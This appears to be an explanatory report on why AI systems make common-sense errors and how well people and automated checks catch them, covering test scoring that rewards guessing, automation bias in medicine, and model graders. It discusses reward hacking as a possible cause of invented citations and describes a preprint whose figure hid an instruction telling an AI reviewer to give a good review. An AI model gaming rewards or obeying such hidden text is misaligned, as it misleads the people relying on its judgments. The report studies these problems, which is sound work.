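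Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, solved nearly every version of the puzzle but did much worse on a similar one that included both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the original puzzle, made public that May, had entered Claude's training data. To show that this could produce such a pattern, they trained a small Llama model on the original puzzle. Its score rose from almost zero to a high level, but it still failed the puzzle with Bob. The experiment makes their suspicion plausible, but there was little time for Claude to learn the puzzle before its release.

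Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles are not very varied, so the swings may differ in size on other everyday questions. The study is better evidence that an average can hide such swings.

The shortcut explanation fits the car wash and dog cases. It may also fit the crisp packet case, since the inspector general thought the software had reacted to the position of a student's hand. It fits the Child Benefit case only loosely, because HMRC officials themselves chose to treat a missing flight record as a sign that someone lived abroad.

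### Tests that reward a guess

Sometimes the sensible response is "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a major reason models keep producing plausible falsehoods (hallucinations). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Their argument begins with how a model first learns, by predicting text. Some facts follow patterns and others don't. Spelling has rules, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a statement is true. They test the model as a judge on an equal mixture of true and false statements, and prove that

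error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is tiny for birthdays because nearly every date is wrong. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, and ordinary training tends to make it small. So if a model misjudges 10% of statements, at least about 20% of the statements it writes will be wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. A simpler estimate applies to facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

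Later training is supposed to correct this, but the scoring can reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right and 997 wrong, and will outscore a model that declines to answer. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

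A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a mistake costs L points, a guess earns p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns none and a wrong answer loses three, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If a wrong answer loses nine points, it should be more than 90% sure. The same arithmetic determines when a gun alert justifies a response. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the penalty in each question so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

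The same four researchers tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a version of the argument published in *Nature*. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a safeguard, each model answered twice and gave no final answer if the two replies disagreed. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also removed some right ones, so their accuracy scores fell. A company that judged the safeguard by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tested for wrong answers.

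Kalai and colleagues report that, with penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. Telling models about the penalty is therefore no substitute for training them to respond to it.

### Replies to the argument about guessing

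Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. They argue that a language model stores statistical links between words and has no representation of what it knows. In their view, it has to continue the text, so it cannot choose between guessing and staying silent, and changing the rewards only changes the style of its answers. They propose an outside program that checks each claim against a structured collection of facts and blocks the answer if any fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

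That success shows that outside checking works when the facts are in the collection, but other methods may work too. A model can write "I don't know" as easily as any other sentence, and Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini often does so and makes far fewer errors than the older o4-mini. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that declining to answer is just another learned pattern of words. That may be true, but the pattern is useful if it appears mostly when the answer would have been wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models could estimate fairly well how likely they were to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

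The same paper describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it relied on a fixed list of facts and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else. Most people would have little use for such a program, so the practical issue is how much less useful a model has to be for each error it avoids.

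*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, that some errors are unavoidable and tests that reward guessing add to them. This seems the most reasonable reading, and it is close to Kalai and colleagues' own view, since their proof about birthdays doesn't involve test scores. Xing, in an article for The Conversation that ScienceAlert republished, adds a commercial reason for doubt. Users want confident answers to everything, so a company may lose customers if its chatbot often declines to answer, whatever the tests reward.

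*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the effect of training directly, with mixed results, by comparing open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On 900 questions about law, science and medicine, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in the trained assistants, but asking for a longer answer did not.

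Naboulsi expected that if rewards for impressive-looking answers were the cause, the increase would be largest where inventing a source was most tempting, but it was not. Models that have learned to follow instructions might instead supply more citations because people ask for them, which gives them more chances to invent one. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and he notes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

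Rewards for guessing don't explain the car-wash error well, because "I don't know" would also be a wrong answer there. They better explain why Whisper transcribes silence as "thanks for watching" when it should write nothing. HMRC's rule had a related defect, although nobody had trained or scored it. It sorted travellers into those who had returned and those who had not, with no category for people whose return was unknown.

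### Facts outside the input

A better method doesn't help when two situations produce the same data but need different answers. For example, of 100 claimants with a flight out and no recorded return, 61 might be at home and 39 might have emigrated, as in HMRC's rollout. If nothing else in the flight data distinguishes them, the best possible rule treats all 100 as still at home and is wrong 39 times. Tuning can't reduce those errors, but another source of information can, and HMRC already had one in its own tax records.

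The reviewer who mistook a clarinet for a rifle had the same difficulty because they didn't know about the dress-up day. So did anyone who had a Xerox scan but not the paper original. The problem was less severe in the frog case because the words themselves contained a strong hint.

This explanation fails for the car wash and the dog, because the question mentions both the car and the car wash, and the picture shows all five of the dog's legs.

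### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

People often attribute such errors to machines' lack of common sense. If common sense means knowing the relevant facts, this explanation is correct for the scanner and HMRC's rule, which contained no knowledge of rooms or holidays, but mostly wrong for language models.

The best evidence comes from Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists. Each describes a person in terms that fit two real scientists, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately, once for each scientist, so they could see whether a model that chose the wrong person had known better. The table shows the results for 2,925 questions:

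| Model | Wrong answers, little reasoning | Wrong answers, more reasoning | Share of wrong answers where the model knew both facts (little / more reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% / 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% / 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% / 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78% / 80% |

The model had both facts wrong in at most 5.5% of the wrong answers. Knowledge still mattered a great deal. With little reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist in 7.9% of questions when it knew both facts and in 34.5% when it didn't. Gemini's high shares of errors made despite knowing both facts mean less than they seem to, because it knew both facts for about 97% of the questions, which left few questions where ignorance could cause an error. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have lowered its error rate.

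Few adults know these facts about scientists. Hu and colleagues therefore also wrote 500 everyday questions that state the deciding condition, so wrong answers can't be due to a missing fact. In one, someone has to submit a receipt to payroll, which scans receipts, while the toll agency will give a refund only for the original. The right choice is to submit a copy, but one model chose the original. DeepSeek was wrong on 36.4% of the 500 questions, Claude on 16.2%, GPT on 8.8% and Gemini on 3.6%.

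A model can state the deciding fact and still not act on it. In one of Jo's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question 20 times under a long set of instructions. It recommended driving in six replies, but mentioned that the car had to be there in only two of them. In five other replies, it mentioned this fact and did not recommend driving. The same kind of failure occurs in SaliTrap when models object to a request and then carry it out anyway.

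"Lacking common sense" is therefore a fair description only if common sense includes using knowledge at the right moment. The repair depends on whether a system lacks facts or fails to use them. Adding facts would have helped HMRC's rule, but a chatbot that already has the relevant facts about car washes needs a better way to detect when they apply.

### People take shortcuts too

One could object that animals and people do this too. Geirhos and colleagues make this point with rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colors apart, despite having poor color vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Students who memorize a chapter without understanding it can do better in a multiple-choice exam than students who understand it. People also guess in exams when a wrong answer isn't penalized, which is why some exams, such as India's entrance exam for engineering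 colleges, deduct points for mistakes.

People make some of these errors too, as they did in the car-wash poll and when they were briefly shown altered animals. The objection is right that taking a shortcut is not by itself a sign of an unusually poor mind, since shortcuts usually save effort and give the correct answer.

The similarity has limits, though. People usually counted the legs correctly when they had two seconds to look. Geirhos and colleagues also note that people recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings but depend on those surroundings much less than networks do.

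Machines' mistakes are also more uniform than people's. If one clerk misreads a digit, the next may read it correctly, but a faulty scanner program makes the same kind of mistake in every office that uses it. Asking a model repeatedly may not help. On the versions of the Alice puzzle that models usually failed, the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote over many attempts would have made a wrong answer more likely.

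### Larger models and longer reasoning

Newer models that reason before answering generally make fewer of these errors. In Hu and colleagues' test, more reasoning cut Claude's error rate by about three-quarters and DeepSeek's by slightly less. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 and made Gemini slightly worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 still hallucinates, but significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons.

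Counting letters shows why reasoning can help. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three every time. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, so the single D is not easy to find. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, needed no new fact to get the right answer, because it spelled out the word and checked one letter at a time.

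Reasoning models also did better on the Alice puzzles, but many remained unstable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a test of difficult school mathematics but 58.8% on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings. A smaller model trained on R1's written reasoning scored 94.3% on the mathematics test and 0.3% on the friends puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much steadier, averaging above 70% across three kinds of puzzle, but Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that the models' training data included similar questions. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the systems of late 2026 would do.

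Increasing model size alone is a less reliable remedy. Larger reasoning models did better on average in the Alice study, but Li and colleagues found that the preference for walking to the car wash did not fall steadily with size across the seven open models they examined. Even the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra does worse when it has to get every variation of an elementary question right.

Longer reasoning also makes each answer cost more. Xing expects cheaper chips to lower the cost of having a model check whether it is sure, but a quick guess will still take less computing than a careful answer. Companies therefore have a reason to keep reasoning short or switched off for questions that look easy, such as the car-wash question.

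## How reliably people catch machine errors

When a company keeps a model's reasoning short to save money, readers have to do more of the checking. Someone eventually noticed the machine's error in all six cases, so people can catch such errors. The cases can't show how often people catch them in routine output, because an error that every reader missed would never have become a case. The human baselines for the car-wash question and the altered pictures don't show this either, because the participants knew they were answering test questions.

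People can overlook an error even when it contradicts something they know well. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the first experiment on this effect, in which Erickson and Mattson told participants that some questions might be distorted. Participants still gave the usual answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions. In a second experiment, participants judged whether a statement beginning with "Moses" was true or false, and they overlooked the wrong name 26.5% of the time.

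Researchers usually measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting errors and counting the ones that get through. Many of these experiments come from medicine. Spotting most of the planted errors takes training that the reviewers had but a layperson lacks, so these are not common-sense errors.

### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

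| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 10.8 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better at rating mammograms when the AI system's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those ratings right. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the least experienced radiologists typically rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

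The radiologists never rated the mammograms without the system. The 12 with wrong suggestions might have been harder than the rest, which would explain part of the drop. A difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a fall of 60 points, but it makes the size of the suggestions' effect uncertain.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later they examined the same mammograms with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. For cancers that the software failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it.

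The software's false alarms had the opposite effect. Of the healthy mammograms it wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 21% without the software and 39% with it. This may be because the software gives each mark a score out of 100, and a low score reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram on which no mark scored above 35. Six of the ten readers raised an alarm without the software, and two did with it.

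These readers therefore did worse mainly where the software marked nothing. The experiment was small, and two-thirds of the mammograms showed cancer. Every reader also worked without the software first, so the order could have affected the results.

False alarms also mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels, with and without software. When the software raised a false alarm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

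### Drafts and advice from language models

A doctor who approves a machine-written message is in much the same position as a police officer who signs a machine-written report. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with a draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit any draft before sending it. They missed about two-thirds of the errors. The doctors may have taken less care than usual because no real patient depended on the replies, but a doctor with a full inbox may be even less careful.

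Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025, in which all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

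Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, and their diagnostic reasoning scored 84.9% on average. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. According to the trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should be able to identify them.

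The 14 points are an average over all six cases, and in three of them both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap averaged about 28 points in the three cases with errors (2 × 14). But the comparison group received correct advice in every case, so even a doctor who ignored ChatGPT completely would have scored lower than a colleague who was given the right diagnosis. Some of the gap may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than accepting bad advice.

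Human checking has worked better elsewhere. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical conversations into notes, cites research in which human editing cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It probably helps that a clinician who was present at the conversation can compare the note with memory. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to notice, because the clinician has to recognise that something is missing.

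*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked court papers in cases where the defendant had not responded. They caught most of an AI assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some. People working alone were less accurate than the assistant on every legal requirement, and those with the assistant gained more from accepting its correct recommendations than they lost from accepting wrong ones.

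### Inspecting spreadsheets

People also miss errors when finding them is their only task. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet in which he had planted eight errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. No machine had suggested that the spreadsheet was correct, so automation bias cannot explain the ones they missed.

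The students knew there might be errors and had nothing else to do, though they were not professional auditors. An office worker who receives a spreadsheet normally wants to use the numbers in it, as does the reader of a scanned cost table.

### How rarity affects human search

People are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, where participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures that imitated X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

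Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in a hospital, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's ordinary work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 mammograms in a test where half showed cancer, and they missed 12%. The difference roughly measures how much people miss in routine work that they are able to see.

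Further laboratory experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) suggest that people miss rare targets because they want stronger evidence before reporting them. People could still distinguish targets from other objects about as well as when targets were common. This caution resembles a trained model's prior and is usually sensible. Someone who sees an odd light in the sky, for example, is right to doubt that it is a flying saucer. In cancer screening, however, a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm.

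The effect would also apply to people who review gun alerts. In the invented example of the school district, reviewers kept all 9.5 real guns that the software flagged. If they missed 30%, they would wrongly dismiss about three. Real guns were rarer in that example than tools were in Wolfe's experiment, so reviewers could miss an even larger share.

Researchers planted errors in 22% of the draft messages, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the cases in the Pakistani trial. Most systems in everyday use make serious errors less often, which makes these medical results harder to apply to daily work. Rarer errors would do less total harm, but reviewers might miss a larger share of them.

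### Why reviewers accept a wrong result

A reviewer who approves a machine's wrong result may have deferred to the machine, or might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure of deference from earlier research. It counts only cases in which someone first reached the right answer and then switched to the machine's wrong one.

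One cause of automation bias is the effort needed to correct an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with labels they believed an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work or when they had a favorable view of AI. In most review, approving something takes less work than challenging it. For example, an officer can approve a draft report in seconds but may have to replay a long recording to challenge one sentence.

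Some deference to software is reasonable. If it is right 94% of the time and its user 90% of the time, a user who always accepts its answer will do better on average than one who always ignores it. But a user who always accepts the answer catches none of the errors that human review is meant to catch.

Time pressure is a less certain cause. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that earlier studies disagree about its effect, which may depend on the task. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so haste alone can't explain their results. Ordinary mammogram reading is much quicker. Taib and colleagues' readers took a median of 25 seconds when the software had marked nothing and 34 seconds when it had marked four or more areas. More marks might draw attention to more cancers, but they also lengthen the reading.

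Fluent wording may make machine-written text more convincing. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluency and citations strongly influenced how people judged language models' answers and could keep them from noticing factual errors. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether confident language increases automation bias among clinicians. To test that, researchers would have to give reviewers the same wrong advice in both polished and clumsy wording.

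Paying closer attention doesn't help a reviewer who has only the data the machine had. In the clarinet and Child Benefit cases, a person reviewing the same data would probably have made the same decision.

### Absurd errors and plausible ones

None of these experiments directly compares how often people catch absurd errors, such as a frog in a police report, and plausible ones, such as a wrong date, when both are planted in the same routine output. The indirect evidence on whether people catch absurd errors more often is mixed.

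Students surveyed in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly complained about invented citations and facts, and seldom about flawed reasoning. The researchers suspect that the students reported errors that were easy to detect rather than those that were common. The survey cannot confirm this, because students could not report errors they didn't notice.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) came closer by planting several types of error in a model's written reasoning and asking readers whether they saw a problem. Readers missed the error and still relied heavily on the answer in 27.5% of trials with a missing step, 14.5% of those with a contradiction and 13.0% of those with a hallucination. A contradiction is easier to see on the page than a missing step, so the result suggests that conspicuous errors get more attention, although a contradiction in an argument is not necessarily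 absurd.

People also judge implausible errors more harshly once they have seen them. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system meant to detect people near railway tracks. Their ratings fell when it missed someone, and fell about 12 points further when the person was easy for a human to see. Because participants were there to evaluate the system, the experiment doesn't show whether a train supervisor would notice the miss during a long shift.

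Noticing an absurd error may not make people more careful afterwards than noticing an understandable one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that sometimes failed to draw a diagram correctly. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams and others on the most complex ones. They then bid money to use the tool on a new diagram, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. Seeing more errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But the average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

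The Moses question is a reason not to assume that people reliably catch absurd errors. A reader who expects the familiar version of a sentence can miss a name that makes it false.

### Which changes to review have worked

Several researchers have asked people to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after giving their own answers.

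For findings on which experts rarely disagree, the results were:

| | Software shown first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the software was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the software was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first seems to have led people to reject more of the software's bad advice, but also more of its good advice. If these figures are right, judging first improves overall accuracy only when the software is wrong more than a third of the time (2 / (2 + 4) = 1/3), and this software was wrong on about 6% of all findings. With so few participants, the four-point gain could also be due to chance. But both groups spent about the same time on each X-ray, so judging first may still be worthwhile where the software's mistakes are especially harmful.

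Those who judged first revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the software had disagreed. Radiologists in another experiment were much easier to sway, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Pesapane and colleagues (2026) had six radiologists rate mammograms and shifted 30% of the software's ratings by one category, a change small enough to be plausible. When the radiologists saw the software's rating first, they followed its wrong ratings in 36.1% of cases. When they judged first, they still gave up a correct rating for a wrong one from the software in 33.9%. Moving a rating by one category may feel like a smaller concession than adding or removing a finding.

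Pesapane and colleagues had more success with heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced the software. With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. But each radiologist worked first without software, then with it, and finally with heatmaps, so practice may account for some of the improvement. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* shows that the supposed AI system in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment could also display heatmaps. Its wrong suggestions still misled most of the radiologists.

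People can also work on parts of a problem without seeing the machine's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions that a model had answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. Seeing the model's two best answers helped people when the model was right, but when it was wrong, they adopted its answer more than half the time. People who answered only parts of the question, without seeing the model's answer, did about as well as unaided people in both cases, so they avoided the harm from wrong answers but lost the benefit of right ones.

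A warning about a particular case can help people decide where to be careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All could consult ChatGPT about six cases, and its recommendations for three of them contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because these doctors saw the general accuracy figure and the case-specific warnings together, the trial can't show which one helped.

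In Panko's experiment, the students inspected the spreadsheet alone and then met in groups of three, which found 83% of the errors. If each student had independently missed 37% of the errors, three together should have found about 95% (1 − 0.37³ ≈ 0.95). They found fewer because people tend to overlook the same difficult errors. The meetings uncovered no new errors, so combining the students' individual lists would have worked as well. A second reader who has already seen the machine's answer, or the first reader's, is likely to add less.

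Planting test errors can help people catch rare ones. Airport security software, for example, inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback. These participants missed fewer targets than people without the practice during the long stretches in between, when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

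This was a laboratory search for objects, and its results may not carry over to written reports. Axon's optional setting for draft police reports applies the same idea to text by planting errors, but only obvious ones. To give officers practice at catching plausible errors, which are harder to spot, the software would have to plant some, such as a threat attributed to the wrong speaker, and then make sure that none of them stayed in the signed report.

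## How automated checks compare with people

Planted errors can train an officer to read drafts more carefully, but the officer still has to catch every mistake unaided. An automated check applies the same test to the millionth item as to the first. But somebody has to decide beforehand what to test for, and the check misses errors outside the test every time.

### Limits on what is plausible

The simplest check is a limit, like the rule that caps the flour in a recipe at 20 cups. eBird, a database run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, uses such limits for the sightings that birdwatchers send in. Local experts set the highest number of each species that the software should accept without question in their region at each time of year. For a bird that nobody expects there, the limit is zero. A sighting goes through up to four steps:

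1. A birdwatcher enters the species and the number of birds.
2. The software compares the number with the limit for that place and date.
3. If the number is too high, the software asks the birdwatcher to confirm it and add details, such as a description or a photograph.
4. A volunteer who knows the local birds examines the details, sometimes asks for more, and decides whether the sighting belongs in the public data.

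A bird-sighting filter with a limit of 100 swans will catch a count of 400 typed instead of 40, but not 41 typed instead of 14. It also won't catch a sighting in which someone mistakes one common finch for another.

The filter also stops some correct records, because birds sometimes turn up in unexpected places. The fourth step is meant for such cases, as the employment check was in HMRC's pilot.

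eBird's filter and its volunteers do different jobs, so it makes little sense to ask which does better. The volunteers can judge photographs, which the filter ignores, but they could hardly review every sighting. Reviewing a million sightings at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. If the filter accepted 99% of them, reviewing the rest would take about 330 hours, but no volunteer would examine the other 990,000, including any that were wrong but plausible.

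A limit tests one number at a time. Comparing two numbers can reveal errors that neither would reveal alone, as the room areas did on Kriesel's building plan. The psychologist Sandra Grinschgl was reading a paper about people who use AI at work when she noticed that the bars in a chart didn't match the numbers printed on them, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Software could compare the bars and labels in every published chart, but only after someone had thought of the test.

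### Phrases that readers noticed first

Some errors are so strange that nobody would have written a rule for them in advance. In 2021, Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov described what they called "tortured phrases" in research papers, such as "counterfeit consciousness" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "bosom peril" instead of "breast cancer". The likely cause is software that disguises copied text by replacing words with synonyms, without regard to which words belong together.

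Cabanac and Labbé's Problematic Paper Screener searches the scientific literature for a list of garbled terms, such as "bosom peril" for "breast cancer". Readers supply new ones as they come across them, and people examine the papers that the search finds. A reader who knew the usual term had to notice the first "bosom peril", but a text search can find the rest far faster and more reliably than any reader.

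These papers had appeared in journals, so editors and reviewers had either missed the phrases or let them pass. This is some evidence that even absurd errors get past people whose job is to read carefully, though some of the journals may have barely reviewed the papers.

A search for listed phrases misses any tortured phrase that nobody has reported yet, and it flags articles that quote such phrases to discuss them. Modern language models write fluent English, so text they paraphrase is unlikely to contain phrases like "bosom peril".

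Invented references are better suited to automated checks, because software can look up whether a cited paper exists. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers this way. Retraction Watch reports that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, roughly ten times the rate in 2023. People are bad at searching for anything so rare, and someone who checked every reference in one new paper a week would find such a case about once in five years.

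People can also miss many faulty references in one article. In May 2026, the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published their own editorial with 31 references. At least nine of the references were to articles that don't exist, or gave the wrong journal or author. The publisher retracted the editorial in November.

Topaz's team used AI to separate invented references from real ones with, for example, a shortened title. Invented references are so rare that this step has to be very accurate. If the AI wrongly flagged only one paper in 1,000, more than a quarter of the reported cases would be false alarms (277 / 1,000). A lookup also can't detect when a real paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

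### A second model as the grader

A second language model can try to judge whether a paragraph of advice makes sense, which a limit or a list cannot do. Researchers now often use one model to grade another's answers. Li and colleagues tested how much such a grader depends on its instructions by having GPT-5.4 grade the same 480 answers to the CORE-100 scenarios under two sets of instructions. Each answer picked one of two labelled options, so a simple program could check whether it was right.

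The neutral instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. With these, GPT-5.4 agreed with the program on all 480 answers. The other instructions also described the hidden precondition that the scenario tests, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. This description was accurate for 360 answers, and GPT-5.4 again graded all of them correctly.

The remaining 120 answers were to versions in which a small edit had removed the precondition. Of these, 96 were correct, but GPT-5.4 marked 95 of them wrong because it graded as if the precondition were still there. Its grades would have put accuracy at under 1% (1/120), when the real figure was 80% (96/120). A researcher who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that models almost always act on preconditions that don't exist.

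The perfect score under neutral instructions is less impressive because the grader was given the correct answer. Matching a reply to an answer key is much easier than noticing an error that nobody has pointed out.

Li and colleagues also compared a model grader with people on HOB, their larger test. Models replied in ordinary sentences, and the open model Qwen3-32B graded the replies. Two people regraded 300 of the replies without seeing Qwen3-32B's grades. On average, they agreed with Qwen3-32B 89.7% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (92.0%). The exception was again the scenarios without a precondition, where one of the two agreed with it only 74.7% of the time.

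A model may follow instructions hidden in the text it is supposed to judge. Nick Brown, who investigates suspicious research, found a preprint with a hidden instruction to give a "balanced but ultimately good review." The instruction was inside a figure, in tiny letters that matched the color of the graph. A human reviewer would probably overlook it, or become suspicious on finding it. The journal's publisher later retracted the paper.

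### Models that review their own work

The most convenient reviewer is the model that wrote the text, but models often leave their own mistakes uncorrected. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether this is because they don't know better. He put the same wrong statement, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. He then let the model continue and measured how often it reached the right answer:

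blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 0.28 / 0.80). A model that recovers from both equally often has a blind spot of zero. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

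The two errors were identical, so missing knowledge can't explain the gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to these models' training examples, which are mostly polished answers that contain no corrections. Reasoning models learn from text full of words like "wait" and "but", so they should have less trouble.

These errors were planted, however. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and showed them to the models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This result is more relevant to anyone who wants a model to check its own answers, and it suggests that presenting a model's real mistakes as someone else's helps it catch few of them.

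In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) counted how often models openly rejected a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96. The claim appeared in the model's own reasoning, and in some versions the researchers repeated it as a message from the user, a calculator's output or a stored note. In ten of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one kind of repetition clearly raised the rejection rate, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 53% of the wrong claims without the repetition and 93% when they were repeated as a message from the user.

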